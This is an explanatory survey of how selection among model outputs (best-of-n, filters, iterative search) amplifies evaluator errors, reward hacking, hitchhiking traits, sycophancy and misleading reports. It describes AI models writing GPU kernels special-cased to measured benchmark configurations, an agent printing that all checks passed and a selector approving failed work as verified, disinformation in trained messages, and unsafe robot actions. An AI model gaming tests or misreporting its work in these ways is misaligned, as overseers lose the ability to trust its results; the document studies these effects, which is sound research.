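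In best-of-n, each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error. The candidate with the highest score usually has both good quality and a favourable error. How much the error contributes to the winner's lead depends on the score's reliability, the fraction of its variance that comes from true quality. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the winner's expected advantage in true quality over the average candidate is its advantage in score multiplied by the reliability. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compares this with the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of selected parents' advantage appears in their offspring.

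Suppose that quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, so that the reliability is one half:

| n | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

As the pool grows, the gap between the winner's score and its quality widens, but its quality also keeps rising. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) proves the corresponding result for citation counts as a measure of a scientific paper's value. If value and error are independent and normal, a paper with more citations has a higher expected value, though by less than the count suggests. An imperfect score can therefore be worth optimising at any pool size, even though it overstates the winner's quality.

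The winner's curse does more harm when most candidates are bad. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a system that proposes changes to itself and keeps those that seem to help. If a change lowers performance by one point, and the measurement error averages zero with a standard deviation of one point, the change will look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, the apparent gain averages about half a point, though the change still lowers performance by one point.

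Random errors cause this problem because they differ between candidates. An error that adds the same amount to every candidate's score doesn't change the ranking, so it has no effect on best-of-n. That amount can differ between tasks, because each candidate competes only with others for the same task. Any other rescaling that preserves the order also leaves the winner unchanged.

A filter with a fixed threshold lacks this protection. In the example with two normal distributions, adding one point to every score would let a threshold of 4 accept candidates whose correct score is only 3. The filter would accept 17 times as many candidates, and the behaviour's share among them would fall from 66% to 15%. With other distributions, the same error could raise the share. An error that adds one point only to candidates with the behaviour does change the ranking, and it would raise their share of accepted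 candidates from 66% to 88%.

### Four ways quality can respond to stronger selection

If random errors need not make quality fall, something else must explain the cases where it does. Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking as a fall in true quality that begins when selection passes a certain strength, while the average score keeps rising and the selected outputs keep diverging from those of single calls. In best-of-n, the strength of selection is the number of candidates. In Wahi's five-output example, quality starts to fall soon after eight candidates.

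Their main theorem concerns the path that average true quality can take. It has three conditions:

- Stronger selection must shift probability towards higher scores throughout the range. In best-of-n, going from n<sub>1</sub> to n<sub>2</sub> candidates multiplies the probability density at rank u by (n<sub>2</sub>/n<sub>1</sub>)·u<sup>n<sub>2</sub>−n<sub>1</sub></sup>, which rises with u.
- The relative rate at which an output gains or loses probability must change continuously with its score and rise with it. For best-of-n this rate is 1/n + log u. At n = 10, a slight increase in n takes probability from outputs below about the 90th percentile and gives it to those above.
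- True quality must be bounded and non-negative. Adding a constant can make any bounded measure non-negative.

The theorem concludes that average true quality either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or turns exactly once. This gives four regimes, which depend on how quality changes with the score at the two ends of the range:

| Regime | Quality as scores rise from the bottom | Quality as scores approach the top |
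|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | Rises | Rises |
| Gain, then loss ("reward hacking") | Rises | Falls |
| Loss, then gain ("reward grokking") | Falls | Rises |
| Immediate loss | Falls | Falls |

The theorem as stated is too broad because it doesn't limit how often quality may rise and fall along the score range. Suppose quality at rank u is 1 + u − 1.5u<sup>10</sup> + u<sup>100</sup>. This is bounded and positive, and best-of-n meets the other two conditions. Yet average quality changes direction twice as n grows. It rises from 1.37 with one candidate to 1.44 with two, falls to 1.06 at n = 40, then climbs back to 1.42 at n = 1,000 and approaches 1.5 after that.

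The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if quality itself turns at most once along the ranking. Let r(u) be the average quality at rank u and r′(u) its slope. The rate at which average quality changes with n is

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> r′(u) · |log u| · u<sup>n</sup> du

This is a weighted sum of the slopes along the ranking. As n grows, the weight shifts steadily towards the top, so the sum can change sign no more times than the slope does. In the counterexample, quality rises, falls and rises again along the ranking, and the average does the same as n grows.

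The table also covers the full theoretical range of selection strengths, including pools of less than one candidate. A real system starts at n = 1, which may already be past the turning point. For example, if quality follows a parabola that peaks below the median score, two candidates give a worse result on average than one. The developer would see an immediate loss, even though this case formally counts as gain, then loss.

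Quality declines in the long run only if the highest-scoring responses are worse than those scoring slightly below them. Noise or exaggeration in the score is not enough. Khalaf and colleagues deliberately built a score with this fault. They took 60,000 responses to one prompt and set the score equal to true quality except in a top slice, where higher scores went with lower quality. As the pool grew, the average quality of the selected responses rose and then fell.

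Dorner and colleagues show that when answers are simply right or wrong, a stricter filter never lowers accuracy if the ROC curve never bends upwards. A curve of this shape means that a higher score never makes an answer less likely to be correct. Such a score can still accept many wrong answers, so accuracy may level off well below 100%.

In the example with two normal distributions, the behaviour's local share falls as the score increases to about 0.3, then rises. If quality means lacking the behaviour, selecting from more candidates first improves quality and then reduces it. The improvement ends after the second candidate.

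### Traits that come along unscored

According to the Price equation, selection makes a trait more common if the trait is correlated with winning, even if it doesn't help a candidate win and the score doesn't measure anything related to it.

Suppose that agents repairing the shop's code sometimes write customers' addresses to an unprotected log file while they look for the fault, and that agents that log a lot also tend to search more thoroughly. Suppose also that 10% of all repairs pass the tests, and that the unsafe logging appears in 60% of the repairs that pass and 20% of those that fail. The base rate is then 24%, and keeping only the repairs that pass raises the rate to 60%. The tests don't check the log file, and deleting the logging code from a repair would not change its result.

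Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, define a hitchhiker trait as one that the reward does not explicitly target but that becomes more or less common because probability shifts between outputs that have it and outputs that lack it. They compare this with what happened when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in 1959, selecting them only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

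Soubki and colleagues' experiments concern reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, rather than selection among the outputs of a fixed model. The Price equation applies to both because a training step also makes some outputs more likely and others less so. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, they gave every answer a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and gave some answers a trait that had no effect on the reward. The trait spread when it was more common among high-quality answers and declined when it was more common among low-quality ones, although the reward rule was the same both times.

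They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right 75% of the time during training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test in two of three runs. The same happened in two of three runs when suggestions were right 90% of the time, and in one of three when they were right half the time. It happened in no runs when they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when training included no suggestions.

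This trait contributes more directly to reward than the one in the simulation, because following a suggestion that is usually right earns reward. Runs with the same settings had different outcomes, so the average correlation alone can predict little. The Price equation accounted for the change in each set of runs to within 0.016 on average, on a scale where 1 means following every suggestion. But it used measurements taken throughout training, so it explained the changes after the fact and did not forecast them.

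A better score can remove the advantage of evaluator gaming, but not that of hitchhiking. If the shop's tests covered more orders, special-cased programs would fail and lose their advantage. The unsafe logging would remain, because it accompanies repairs that work. Even a perfect measure of whether customers pay the right fee would raise the share of unsafe logging to its share among correct repairs.

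## Evaluator errors that selection brings to the top

Choosing among many outputs can favour an evaluator's mistakes. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe and colleagues (2021) trained a model to judge solutions to school mathematics problems and returned the solution it rated highest. Accuracy rose as the number of candidates per problem increased to about 400, then began to fall. They suggested that a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that fooled the judging model. Their accuracy figures don't show how often a single call produced such a solution.

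Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the decline more systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model as a substitute for true quality and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As a smaller model chose among more candidates, its own score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. The gain in the large model's score was close to d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence of the selected outputs from single outputs, and α and β depend on the smaller model. By this formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. Small pools were still useful. OpenAI reports that people were significantly more likely to prefer answers from its web-browsing model WebGPT when each was the best of four.

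A fall in average quality doesn't show which outputs caused it. Identifying them requires a second evaluator that is more reliable than the one making the selection.

### Weak tests as the filter

Stroebl and colleagues tested models on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, using the original tests as the filter and extended sets of tests as the standard of truth. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model. They counted a program as correct if it passed all the extended tests, so if those tests also miss some faults, the true error rates would be higher than the reported ones.

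The behaviour to track here is a false positive, a wrong program that passes the original tests. Stroebl and colleagues mainly report its share among accepted programs, but the rates they fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval also give its share among single calls:

| Tasks | False positives among single calls | False positives among accepted programs |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 3% | 4% |
| Harder | 22% | 63% |
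| All, with unlimited attempts | 11% | 28% |

The filter almost triples the share of false positives on the harder tasks, because all of them pass and only 17% of the other programs do. It changes the share little on the easier tasks, because about 90% of the other programs pass too.

On any given task, more attempts don't change the share of a model's accepted programs that are correct. That share is the ceiling on the model's accuracy, so a weak model can never catch up with a strong one whose single-call accuracy is above the weak model's ceiling. Stroebl and colleagues found many such cases when they used GPT-4o as the strong model. On both benchmarks, models with lower single-call accuracy had lower ceilings, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families.

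Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. For 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct, and the difference between weak and strong models was even larger on these tasks. People wrote the study's tests. Many working systems use tests written by a language model, which might miss different faults or reject correct programs.

### When wrong outputs have a cost

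The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a false positive does. Stroebl and colleagues gave a system one point for returning a correct program, subtracted a penalty for a false positive, and gave nothing if no program passed. They subtracted nothing for computing. For each of four models, they took 200 programs per HumanEval task, shuffled them 1,000 times, and averaged the points for every possible limit on attempts. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

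The reason is again that later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where accepted programs are more often wrong. The model that Stroebl and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B shows how quickly this happens:

| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard, if all earlier attempts failed | Chance that a program accepted on this attempt is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |
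| 4 | over 99% | 38% |

With a penalty of c points, using an accepted program raises the expected score only if its probability of being correct is above c/(1 + c). For a penalty of one point, this threshold is 50%, so the system should give up after two attempts. For four points, the threshold is 80%, so the system should try only once. If the penalty exceeds about five points, even a program that passes on the first attempt isn't worth using.

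Without a penalty for false positives, more attempts never hurt, because returning one is no worse than returning nothing. The case for few attempts therefore depends on the size of the penalty, which Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate for real software. It probably varies widely. A hidden fault in a security-critical program may do harm that far outweighs the benefit of a correct program, while a fault in a throwaway script may do almost none.

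False positives were also worse in ways that the tests don't measure. Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow conventions for naming, comments and length, then checked the programs that passed the original tests. False positives broke the conventions more often than correct programs did, for every model and on all four measures. The comparison leaves out programs that failed the tests, so it doesn't show whether selection leads to worse style than a single call does.

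Of ten false positives chosen at random for inspection, some contained errors of logic, some mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and some were too slow on large inputs. One task was to pick out the positive numbers in a list. The accepted program turned decimals into whole numbers, which the original tests could not detect because their lists contained only whole numbers. These errors look like ordinary programming mistakes rather than attempts to exploit the tests.

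### Stronger models' errors pass more often

Iyengar reanalysed the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released and measured how often the original tests accept wrong programs. The HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Models ranked almost the same by this rate as by accuracy on single calls, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval (1 would be a perfect match) and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP. These results are not independent evidence, because they come from the same programs. Iyengar also ran 80,403 programs from CodeContests, a set of competition problems, and found the same order among three models.

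This may seem to contradict Stroebl and colleagues, who found more false positives with weaker models. But Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. A model's accuracy links the two. Suppose, for illustration, that a weak model is right on 10% of single calls and a strong one on 90%, that all tasks are alike, and that the tests accept every correct program. Combined with Iyengar's two rates, this gives:

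| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single call | 10% | 90% |
| Wrong programs that pass | 1.5% | 31% |
| Single calls that give a false positive | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Accepted programs that are wrong | 12% | 3.3% |

The strong model's wrong programs pass about 20 times as often as the weak model's. But the strong model writes only a ninth as many wrong programs and nine times as many correct ones, so the odds that an accepted program is wrong are about a quarter of the weak model's.

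In this example, the strong model produces false positives on more than twice as many single calls as the weak model, yet false positives are more common among the weak model's selected outputs. Selection multiplies the weak model's false-positive rate by almost nine and leaves the strong model's nearly unchanged. The weak model writes so few correct programs that false positives make up a larger share of those the tests accept. Ranking models by their false-positive rate on single calls could therefore give the reverse of their order after selection.

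Stronger models' errors probably pass more often because they are subtler. A weak model's wrong programs may fail on ordinary inputs, which any test would catch, while a strong model's may fail only on unusual ones. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

Iyengar found that a similar pattern with reward models came from the choice of threshold. Nineteen reward models scored answers to MATH-500 problems from Llama 3.1 70B and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. With the same threshold for both language models, 16 of the 19 reward models passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each language model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, only nine reward models passed the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is about what chance would give. The reward models had scored the larger model's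 answers higher overall, whether right or wrong. Pass-or-fail tests have no threshold to adjust in this way.

### A search for faster GPU programs

In the experiments described above, a model answered the same prompt many times. Other systems show the model the best result so far and ask for an improvement. Gallego (2026) studied such a system in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, using 10 tasks from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. Each task was to write a fast GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The component models were Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

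Every search starts from a working kernel and repeats these steps for 10 to 15 rounds:

1. The model reads the task, the best kernel so far and the latest results, and writes a new kernel.
2. The system checks the kernel's output and times it on a few configurations, usually three, which differ in the size of the problem or in other settings.
3. The score is the geometric mean of the speeds, each as a fraction of what the hardware can reach. Any wrong output makes the score zero.
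4. The new kernel replaces the current best only if its score is higher.

After the search, Gallego timed the final kernel on a configuration that the search had never measured. The task specifications required each kernel to work for general settings, which it reads at run time.

Of 65 searches, 53 ended with a kernel at least 5% faster than the starting one on the measured configurations. In 16 of these 53 wins, or 30%, the gain did not transfer, meaning that the kernel was less than 5% faster on the held-out configuration or gave wrong results there. Twelve of the 16 kernels were slower than the starting kernel or wrong. Gallego traced each failure to a cause:

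| Cause | Wins | Example: measured speed-up | Same kernel on the held-out configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code tuned for the measured configurations and slow on others | 9 | 8.1 times | 0.9 times |
| Wrong results from code that never ran during the search | 2 | 36.5 times | Wrong output |
| A method that suited the measured data or sizes | 3 | 6.9 times | 1.02 times |
| No room for improvement on the held-out configuration | 2 | 1.4 times | 1.01 times |

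The first example is a kernel written by Claude Opus 4.7. It reads a parameter d, which was 2 in every measured configuration. If d is 2, the kernel runs an optimised routine. For any other value it runs general code, which never ran during measurement, so the search did not select for improvements to it. The held-out configuration had d = 3 and therefore ran the general code. The specification forbade kernels to fix such values in advance, and this kernel complies because it reads d before it branches. In its note on the change, the model called d = 2 "the benchmark case".

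The example of wrong results is a kernel by Gemini 3.1 Pro that supported two kinds of modular arithmetic, although the search used only one. The code for the unused kind contained a wrong constant. GPT-5.5 wrote a similar branch for the same task with the right constant, but the search could not distinguish the correct branch from the faulty one. GPT-5.5's kernel was 46 times as fast as the starting kernel on the measured configurations and 27 times as fast on the held-out one.

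Gallego classifies the 11 kernels in the table's first two groups as gaming, the three in the third group as overfitting, and the last two as benign. Gallego also counts as gaming four kernels that passed the held-out check, because they contained a special branch for the held-out configuration, which the specifications of three tasks had named by mistake. This brings the gaming total to 15 of the 53 wins, or 28%.

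These figures cover only the final kernels. Gallego gives no rate for single proposals, so the study can't show how much selection amplified the behaviour. The prompts may also have contributed, because they included an explanation of how the score worked, the speed on each measured configuration and the current best kernel. A model with this information might write specialised kernels on most calls, even without selection. Gallego's conclusion that "selection pressure alone produces the gaming" therefore goes beyond the evidence. Gallego has released every proposal, including the rejected ones, so other researchers could count how often such branches appear before selection.

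There is better evidence that the selector favoured specialised kernels once they appeared. Gallego followed three searches round by round. The measured and held-out speeds changed similarly until a specialised kernel became the current best. After that, the measured score kept rising, but on the held-out configuration the kernel became slower than the starting one or gave wrong results.

### Gaming or ordinary overfitting

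Overfitting means fitting the peculiarities of the particular cases measured. It can occur whenever someone repeatedly uses the same cases to choose between programs, even if none of the programs is meant to exploit them.

For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded searches by four systems that repeatedly revise programs and keep good ones. Ten of the tasks came from AtCoder, which runs programming contests. The searches used public tests, and the researchers later scored the results on private ones. In nine of 30 cases, the public score rose but the private score fell. Six of these losses were at most 200 rating points, and the other three were between 489 and 1,995.

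Pelleriti and colleagues also measured the effect on selected programs without giving a rate for single proposals. They call the nine cases overfitting and don't report any special-casing of the tests. Across all their tasks, the most common kind of edit changed numerical constants, and such changes can easily fit a particular set of tests. Although the two studies define failure differently, nine of 30 is close to Gallego's 16 of 53, so a transfer rate alone can't distinguish gaming from overfitting.

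Gallego also proves that a search needs very little feedback to overfit. Suppose that test cases come in m equally common kinds which a program can tell apart, and that the score is an average over N random cases. By chance, some kinds will be more common in this sample than others. A search can exploit this as follows:

1. Put the kinds into pairs.
2. For each pair, try a program that scores σ points above a reference program on one kind and σ points below it on the other. If it beats the reference overall, the first kind is the more common one in the sample.
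3. Build a final program that does better on the more common kind in every pair and worse on the other.

The final program is no better than the reference, because its gains and losses cancel out over all possible cases. If N is at least 4m, its measured score is still higher on average, by at least (σ/8)·√(m/N). In Gallego's simulation with 48 cases of 12 kinds, six comparisons raised the measured score by about 14 points on a 100-point scale when σ was as large as possible.

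Gallego gives an upper limit on this inflation too. If the only feedback in a ten-round search is whether each new program beats the current best, it takes about 530 random configurations to guarantee with 95% confidence that no program's measured score exceeds its true score by more than a tenth of the scale. The kernel tasks had about three configurations each, and the models received detailed timings, so overfitting was to be expected even without gaming.

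The code of some kernels supports the stronger description. A branch that tests for exactly the measured sizes, with slow general code for everything else, is hard to attribute to chance. But branches alone don't show gaming, since programmers often write fast routines for common cases. On one task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote separate code for each of the three values the specification allowed and optimised all three. Gallego counts this as a genuine improvement, and the kernel was 6% faster on the held-out configuration. For Gallego, the sign of gaming is code that singles out the measured cases and neglects the rest.

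That criterion is hard to apply when a kernel contains no new branch. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 sped up a multiplication routine by using small tables. Each thread uses the routine three times on the measured configurations and 15 times on the held-out one. On the held-out configuration, the kernel runs out of fast storage and takes about three times as long as the starting kernel. That configuration does not appear in the model's notes. Gallego classes the kernel as gamed, but ordinary overfitting explains it at least as well.

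The two kernels with wrong results may also not belong in the gamed group. Both had faults in code that the search never ran, and programmers make such mistakes even when there is no benchmark to exploit. Removing these two and the multiplication kernel leaves eight of the original 11.

The grades are somewhat uncertain. Claude Fable 5 assigned them under written rules and had to cite specific code or measurements for each. A second AI grader, which could not see the first grades, chose the same category for 15 of the 21 kernels. The two graders agreed on 18 when the question was simply whether a kernel was gamed or benign. Most of their disagreements were about borderline cases, including the multiplication kernel.

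Gallego ran nine new searches with the accidental disclosures of held-out configurations and nine without them. Four of the searches with the disclosures produced a special branch for the held-out configuration, and all four stopped doing so when the specification no longer named it. Without the disclosures, one other search produced a branch for a held-out value that is a public standard, but it optimised the code for every value. The models probably wrote the four branches because the prompt named the values, and the branches survived because they came with faster code for the measured cases. Neither overfitting to the measured cases nor selection can explain the four branches, because the search never timed the held-out configuration and a branch for it could not raise the score.

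Chance affects which shortcut a search finds. Gallego repeated three of the searches with Claude Opus 4.7. The search that had produced the branch for d = 2 now produced a kernel without one, but this kernel was again about 11% slower than the starting one on the held-out configuration. It had optimised the arithmetic only for the measured cases. The search for a faster multiplication kernel found no improvement the second time. The third search produced a genuine improvement both times.

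The false positives on HumanEval can be explained without gaming or overfitting through repeated feedback. The models wrote each program without seeing earlier results, and the mistakes that Stroebl and colleagues describe are ordinary. A filter still made such programs almost three times as common on the harder tasks, because the tests could not detect their faults.

The cause affects how much a larger sample of tests would help. If a program's advantage comes from chance differences between the sample and the full range of cases, that advantage shrinks as the sample grows. But more measurements with d = 2 would never have exposed the slow code for d = 3, because the sample contained no cases with d = 3.

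## Unsafe shortcuts and deceptive outputs, with and without intent

The wrong programs that passed HumanEval's tests were ordinary mistakes, but they looked correct to anyone who trusted the tests. Selection could also make a false claim of success or a dangerous action look correct. The right response to such an output depends partly on whether the component model had detected any problem.

### Three origins of a misleading output

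Suppose the shop's system returns a repair with a note saying that customers now pay the right fees, when they don't. The note may be a convincing error, a mistake that survives because it persuades the judge. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* describes one such error. An agent had to merge user data from three files and label conflicting values source_a, source_b and source_c. At each turn, a selector model chose among eight proposed actions. At one turn, six of the proposed scripts used the right labels, but the selector picked one that used a, b and c, partly because it would write and run the script in one step. The agent later checked its output against its own wrong labels and printed that all checks had passed. The selector then approved the submission as "fully complete and verified", but the attempt failed. Without a selector, the same agent had passed in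 all four runs.

The note may instead come from a knowing shortcut, where the model has worked out that the method breaks the rules or that the claim is false, and on some calls goes ahead anyway. For example, its reasoning might identify the fault in the fee calculation and then propose looking up the ten expected fees because that is quicker. Evidence this clear is often missing. When NIST, the US standards agency, evaluates models, it counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that. One of its examples is agents that searched a code repository's history for information about later versions. This definition works well for deciding whether a test score is valid, but it doesn't separate knowing shortcuts from innocent ones.

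Finally, the note may reflect a habit that is common in single calls because training has rewarded it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign messages and posts about news stories. A simulated audience of 20 characters chose between two versions of each message, and the models then learned to imitate the winners. After this training, the share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.0%, despite instructions to stay truthful. In campaign messages, the share rose from 5.7% to 7.0% for Qwen and from 5.1% to 6.4% for Llama. In Llama's posts, it fell from 7.8% to 6.6%.

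Choosing the better of two messages can at most double the rate of a behaviour. If the training stories had the same base rate as the test stories, at most 3.3% of Qwen's winning posts contained disinformation. Training may therefore have made disinformation more common than selection alone could. With 1,024 test stories, however, the excess is about seven posts, which could be due to chance. The comparison is between models before and after training, so it doesn't show how much the audience's choices contributed.

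### A thousand sincere reports

A system can mislead people even if every model call produces an honest report. Suppose a company wants to know whether a supplement helps people sleep, and it has no effect. The system makes 1,000 model calls, each of which analyses records from a different random group of customers and accurately reports the result. Most of the groups show little difference, but a few show a large one by chance. The system returns only the report that its judge rates most convincing.

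If the judge prefers large, clear improvements, the winning report will typically describe one about 3.2 standard errors above zero. A single study of a useless supplement would produce such a result less than once in a thousand times. Even if every sentence in the report is true, the company will still conclude that the supplement works. The report doesn't mention the other 999 because the call that wrote it had no access to them. Scientific journals that publish only striking results mislead their readers in the same way.

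One argument for calling this system deceptive is that the company receives this report because it is convincing, whether or not it is true. Harmless hoverflies came to look like wasps because birds tended to spare the ones that did, and biologists call this deceptive even though no fly intends it. The company is also misled as badly as it would be by a lie. Most people would call a human editor dishonest for commissioning 1,000 studies and passing on only the most striking one without comment.

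But the editor knows about the other studies and hides them. No single call in the system has that information, and the developer may never have thought about the problem. If misleading someone were enough, a thermometer that reads too high would be deceptive too. Calling the system deceptive can also create false expectations. A model that aims to mislead might do so on other tasks, or behave differently when it detects a test. A pure selection effect gives no reason to expect either. It leaves no plan to mislead in the calls' reasoning for an investigator to find, and it ends when someone removes the selector.

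The disagreement is largely about whether "deceptive" should describe an effect or an aim. The winning report is deceptive in the sense defined earlier, because it misleads its reader. Calling the whole system deceptive adds little unless it is clear which part produces the effect. Here the remedy is to change the selector or tell the reader about the other reports, because retraining the model to be more honest would change nothing.

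### Replacing the judge

To find the responsible part, an investigator can save the whole pool of candidates, then select from it with the original judge, with a judge that has different weaknesses, and at random. In the supplement example, a judge that preferred evidence of harm would return a report that the supplement ruins people's sleep, reversing the misleading conclusion even though the 1,000 reports were the same. A random choice would usually return a report of little or no effect.

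The three origins lead to different predictions:

| Origin | Random choice from the pool | A judge with different weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing error | Seldom misleads in this way | The misleading content changes or disappears |
| Knowing shortcut, seldom taken | Seldom misleads in this way | The shortcut disappears unless the new judge also favours it |
| Trained habit | Often misleads in this way | The habit mostly remains unless the new judge rejects it |

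The test can show whether the judge made the misleading content common, but it can't distinguish a convincing error from a knowing shortcut. That requires evidence of what the model had worked out during the call that produced the content.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a similar experiment. The small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then judged them without running them or seeing a correct solution. Hidden tests determined which programs were correct. The model approved 47% of single programs, of which 27% were correct. With the best of 16, it approved 88%, but only 29% were correct.

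Selection therefore left the share of wrong programs almost unchanged, at about seven in ten, but more of the wrong programs it returned looked right. At most 47% of single programs were both wrong and approved. Among selected programs, the share was at least 59%, because 88% were approved and only 29% were correct.

Zhou then gave the same 1,920 programs to other judges and measured the gap between the share of selected programs each judge approved and the share that were correct. With 16 candidates, the gap was 59 percentage points for the original judge and 38 for the larger Qwen3-8B. Judges from the Llama and Mistral families rejected too many programs under a strict prompt and approved far too many under a lenient one. When Qwen3-8B had to commit to its own solution before judging, its gap fell to 23 points. The same requirement raised the gap for Qwen3-1.7B to 64 points, because most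 of its own solutions were wrong.

The size of the problem thus depends heavily on the judge, as one would expect of convincing errors. But each gap is based on the approval of the same judge that selected the programs, so it doesn't show how anyone else would judge them. Judges can also share weaknesses. In a related set of programs, about one wrong program in six fooled all three judges that Zhou compared. So even if a different judge also accepts misleading content, that doesn't prove the model meant to mislead.

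### Robot movements that only look safe

Convincing errors can also occur when a model's output isn't language. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. At each decision, the system sampled up to 75 short sequences of movements, predicted where each would lead, and carried out the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. The researchers added errors to the predictions but not to the simulated world in which the robot acted. In one condition, the predicted positions of objects were wrong by about 10 centimetres in each direction. In two others, the predicted arm responded too weakly or too strongly.

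They ran 60 task cases ten times in each condition. A safe completion means that the robot finished the task without breaking any safety rule:

| Selection | Safe completions | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, accurate predictions | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| 75 candidates, faulty predictions | 47.0% | 9.1% |

Accurate predictions cut violations by more than half. Faulty ones still reduced them on average, but only by about a fifth as much.

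Some tasks became more dangerous as the number of candidates grew. On the hardest tasks near simulated human hands, with an arm predicted to respond too strongly, going from 30 to 75 candidates lowered safe completions from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. A larger set of runs showed a similar change. When the robot had to place a banana and the predicted arm responded too weakly, violations rose from four runs in ten with five candidates to eight in ten with 50, although the robot finished the task every time, which is the pattern of an unsafe shortcut. When it had to hand over a can of soda, the faulty positions caused no violations, but completions fell from five in ten with five candidates to one in ten with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, so the examples don't show how common such reversals are.

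An unsafe movement can be selected in two ways. The predictor may flag the violation, but the movement's progress score outweighs the penalty. This can happen even when the predictions are accurate, and it reflects how the designers weighted safety. Alternatively, the predictor may miss the violation. To count such misses, Khattar and colleagues took saved decisions from the condition with faulty positions, discarded every candidate with a predicted violation, and chose the remaining one with the best progress score. The number of chosen movements that actually broke a safety rule was 95 when they used the first five candidates at each decision and 161 when they used all 75.

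Part of that rise may come from 268 decisions at which none of the first five candidates looked safe. The count excludes these decisions for the pool of five but includes them for the pool of 75. With the two faulty arms, which don't have this complication, missed violations rose from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42 as the pools grew. A stricter filter based on the same predictions could not have caught these violations, because the predictor had rated all of the movements safe. Wachi and colleagues' theorem about unsafe outputs that pass a safety model describes the same weakness.

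### Flattery and persuasion

People and models of their preferences may judge a reply to be better because it agrees with the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how selection affects sycophancy. They sampled 32 replies per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and chose among them with the preference model used to train Claude 2.

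As the pool grew, Sharma and colleagues found more flattery in the model's feedback on users' arguments, but the model became less likely to adopt a user's mistaken suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. They then added a request for truthful answers to the start of each dialogue before the preference model scored it. The preference model consistently chose less sycophantic replies with this request than without it.

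In another experiment, they told a model to agree with users' misconceptions and sampled 4,096 replies to each one. For the hardest misconceptions, the preference model selected a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have done so about 25% of the time, presumably because some sets of replies contained no truthful one. Since both judges chose from the same replies, about two thirds of the sycophancy in the preference model's selections was due to its own preferences. Its selections were still more truthful than replies from single calls, because the model writing the replies had been told to agree with the misconceptions.

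Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They used prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, and generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they then ran best-of-n with a different language model, larger pools made sycophancy more common on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others. These changes would partly cancel out in an average over all prompts.

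The reward measurements may partly reflect style. The agreeing and correcting replies came from different instructions, and a reward model may score an encouraging tone highly whether or not the reply is true. The direction in which replies changed under selection is stronger evidence, because those replies came from another model that was given neither instruction.

Two studies from November 2026 suggest that people's preferences only partly explain sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examined three collections of human choices between replies. The preferred replies were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measured three families of open models after each stage of training. The final models were more sycophantic than the base models, but preference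 training was not the main cause. On one measure, based on mathematical and medical questions, the base models already had high rates of sycophancy, and preference training raised the rate in only one family, by 3.3 percentage points. Sycophancy is common in single calls to models like these, so selection isn't needed to make it frequent.

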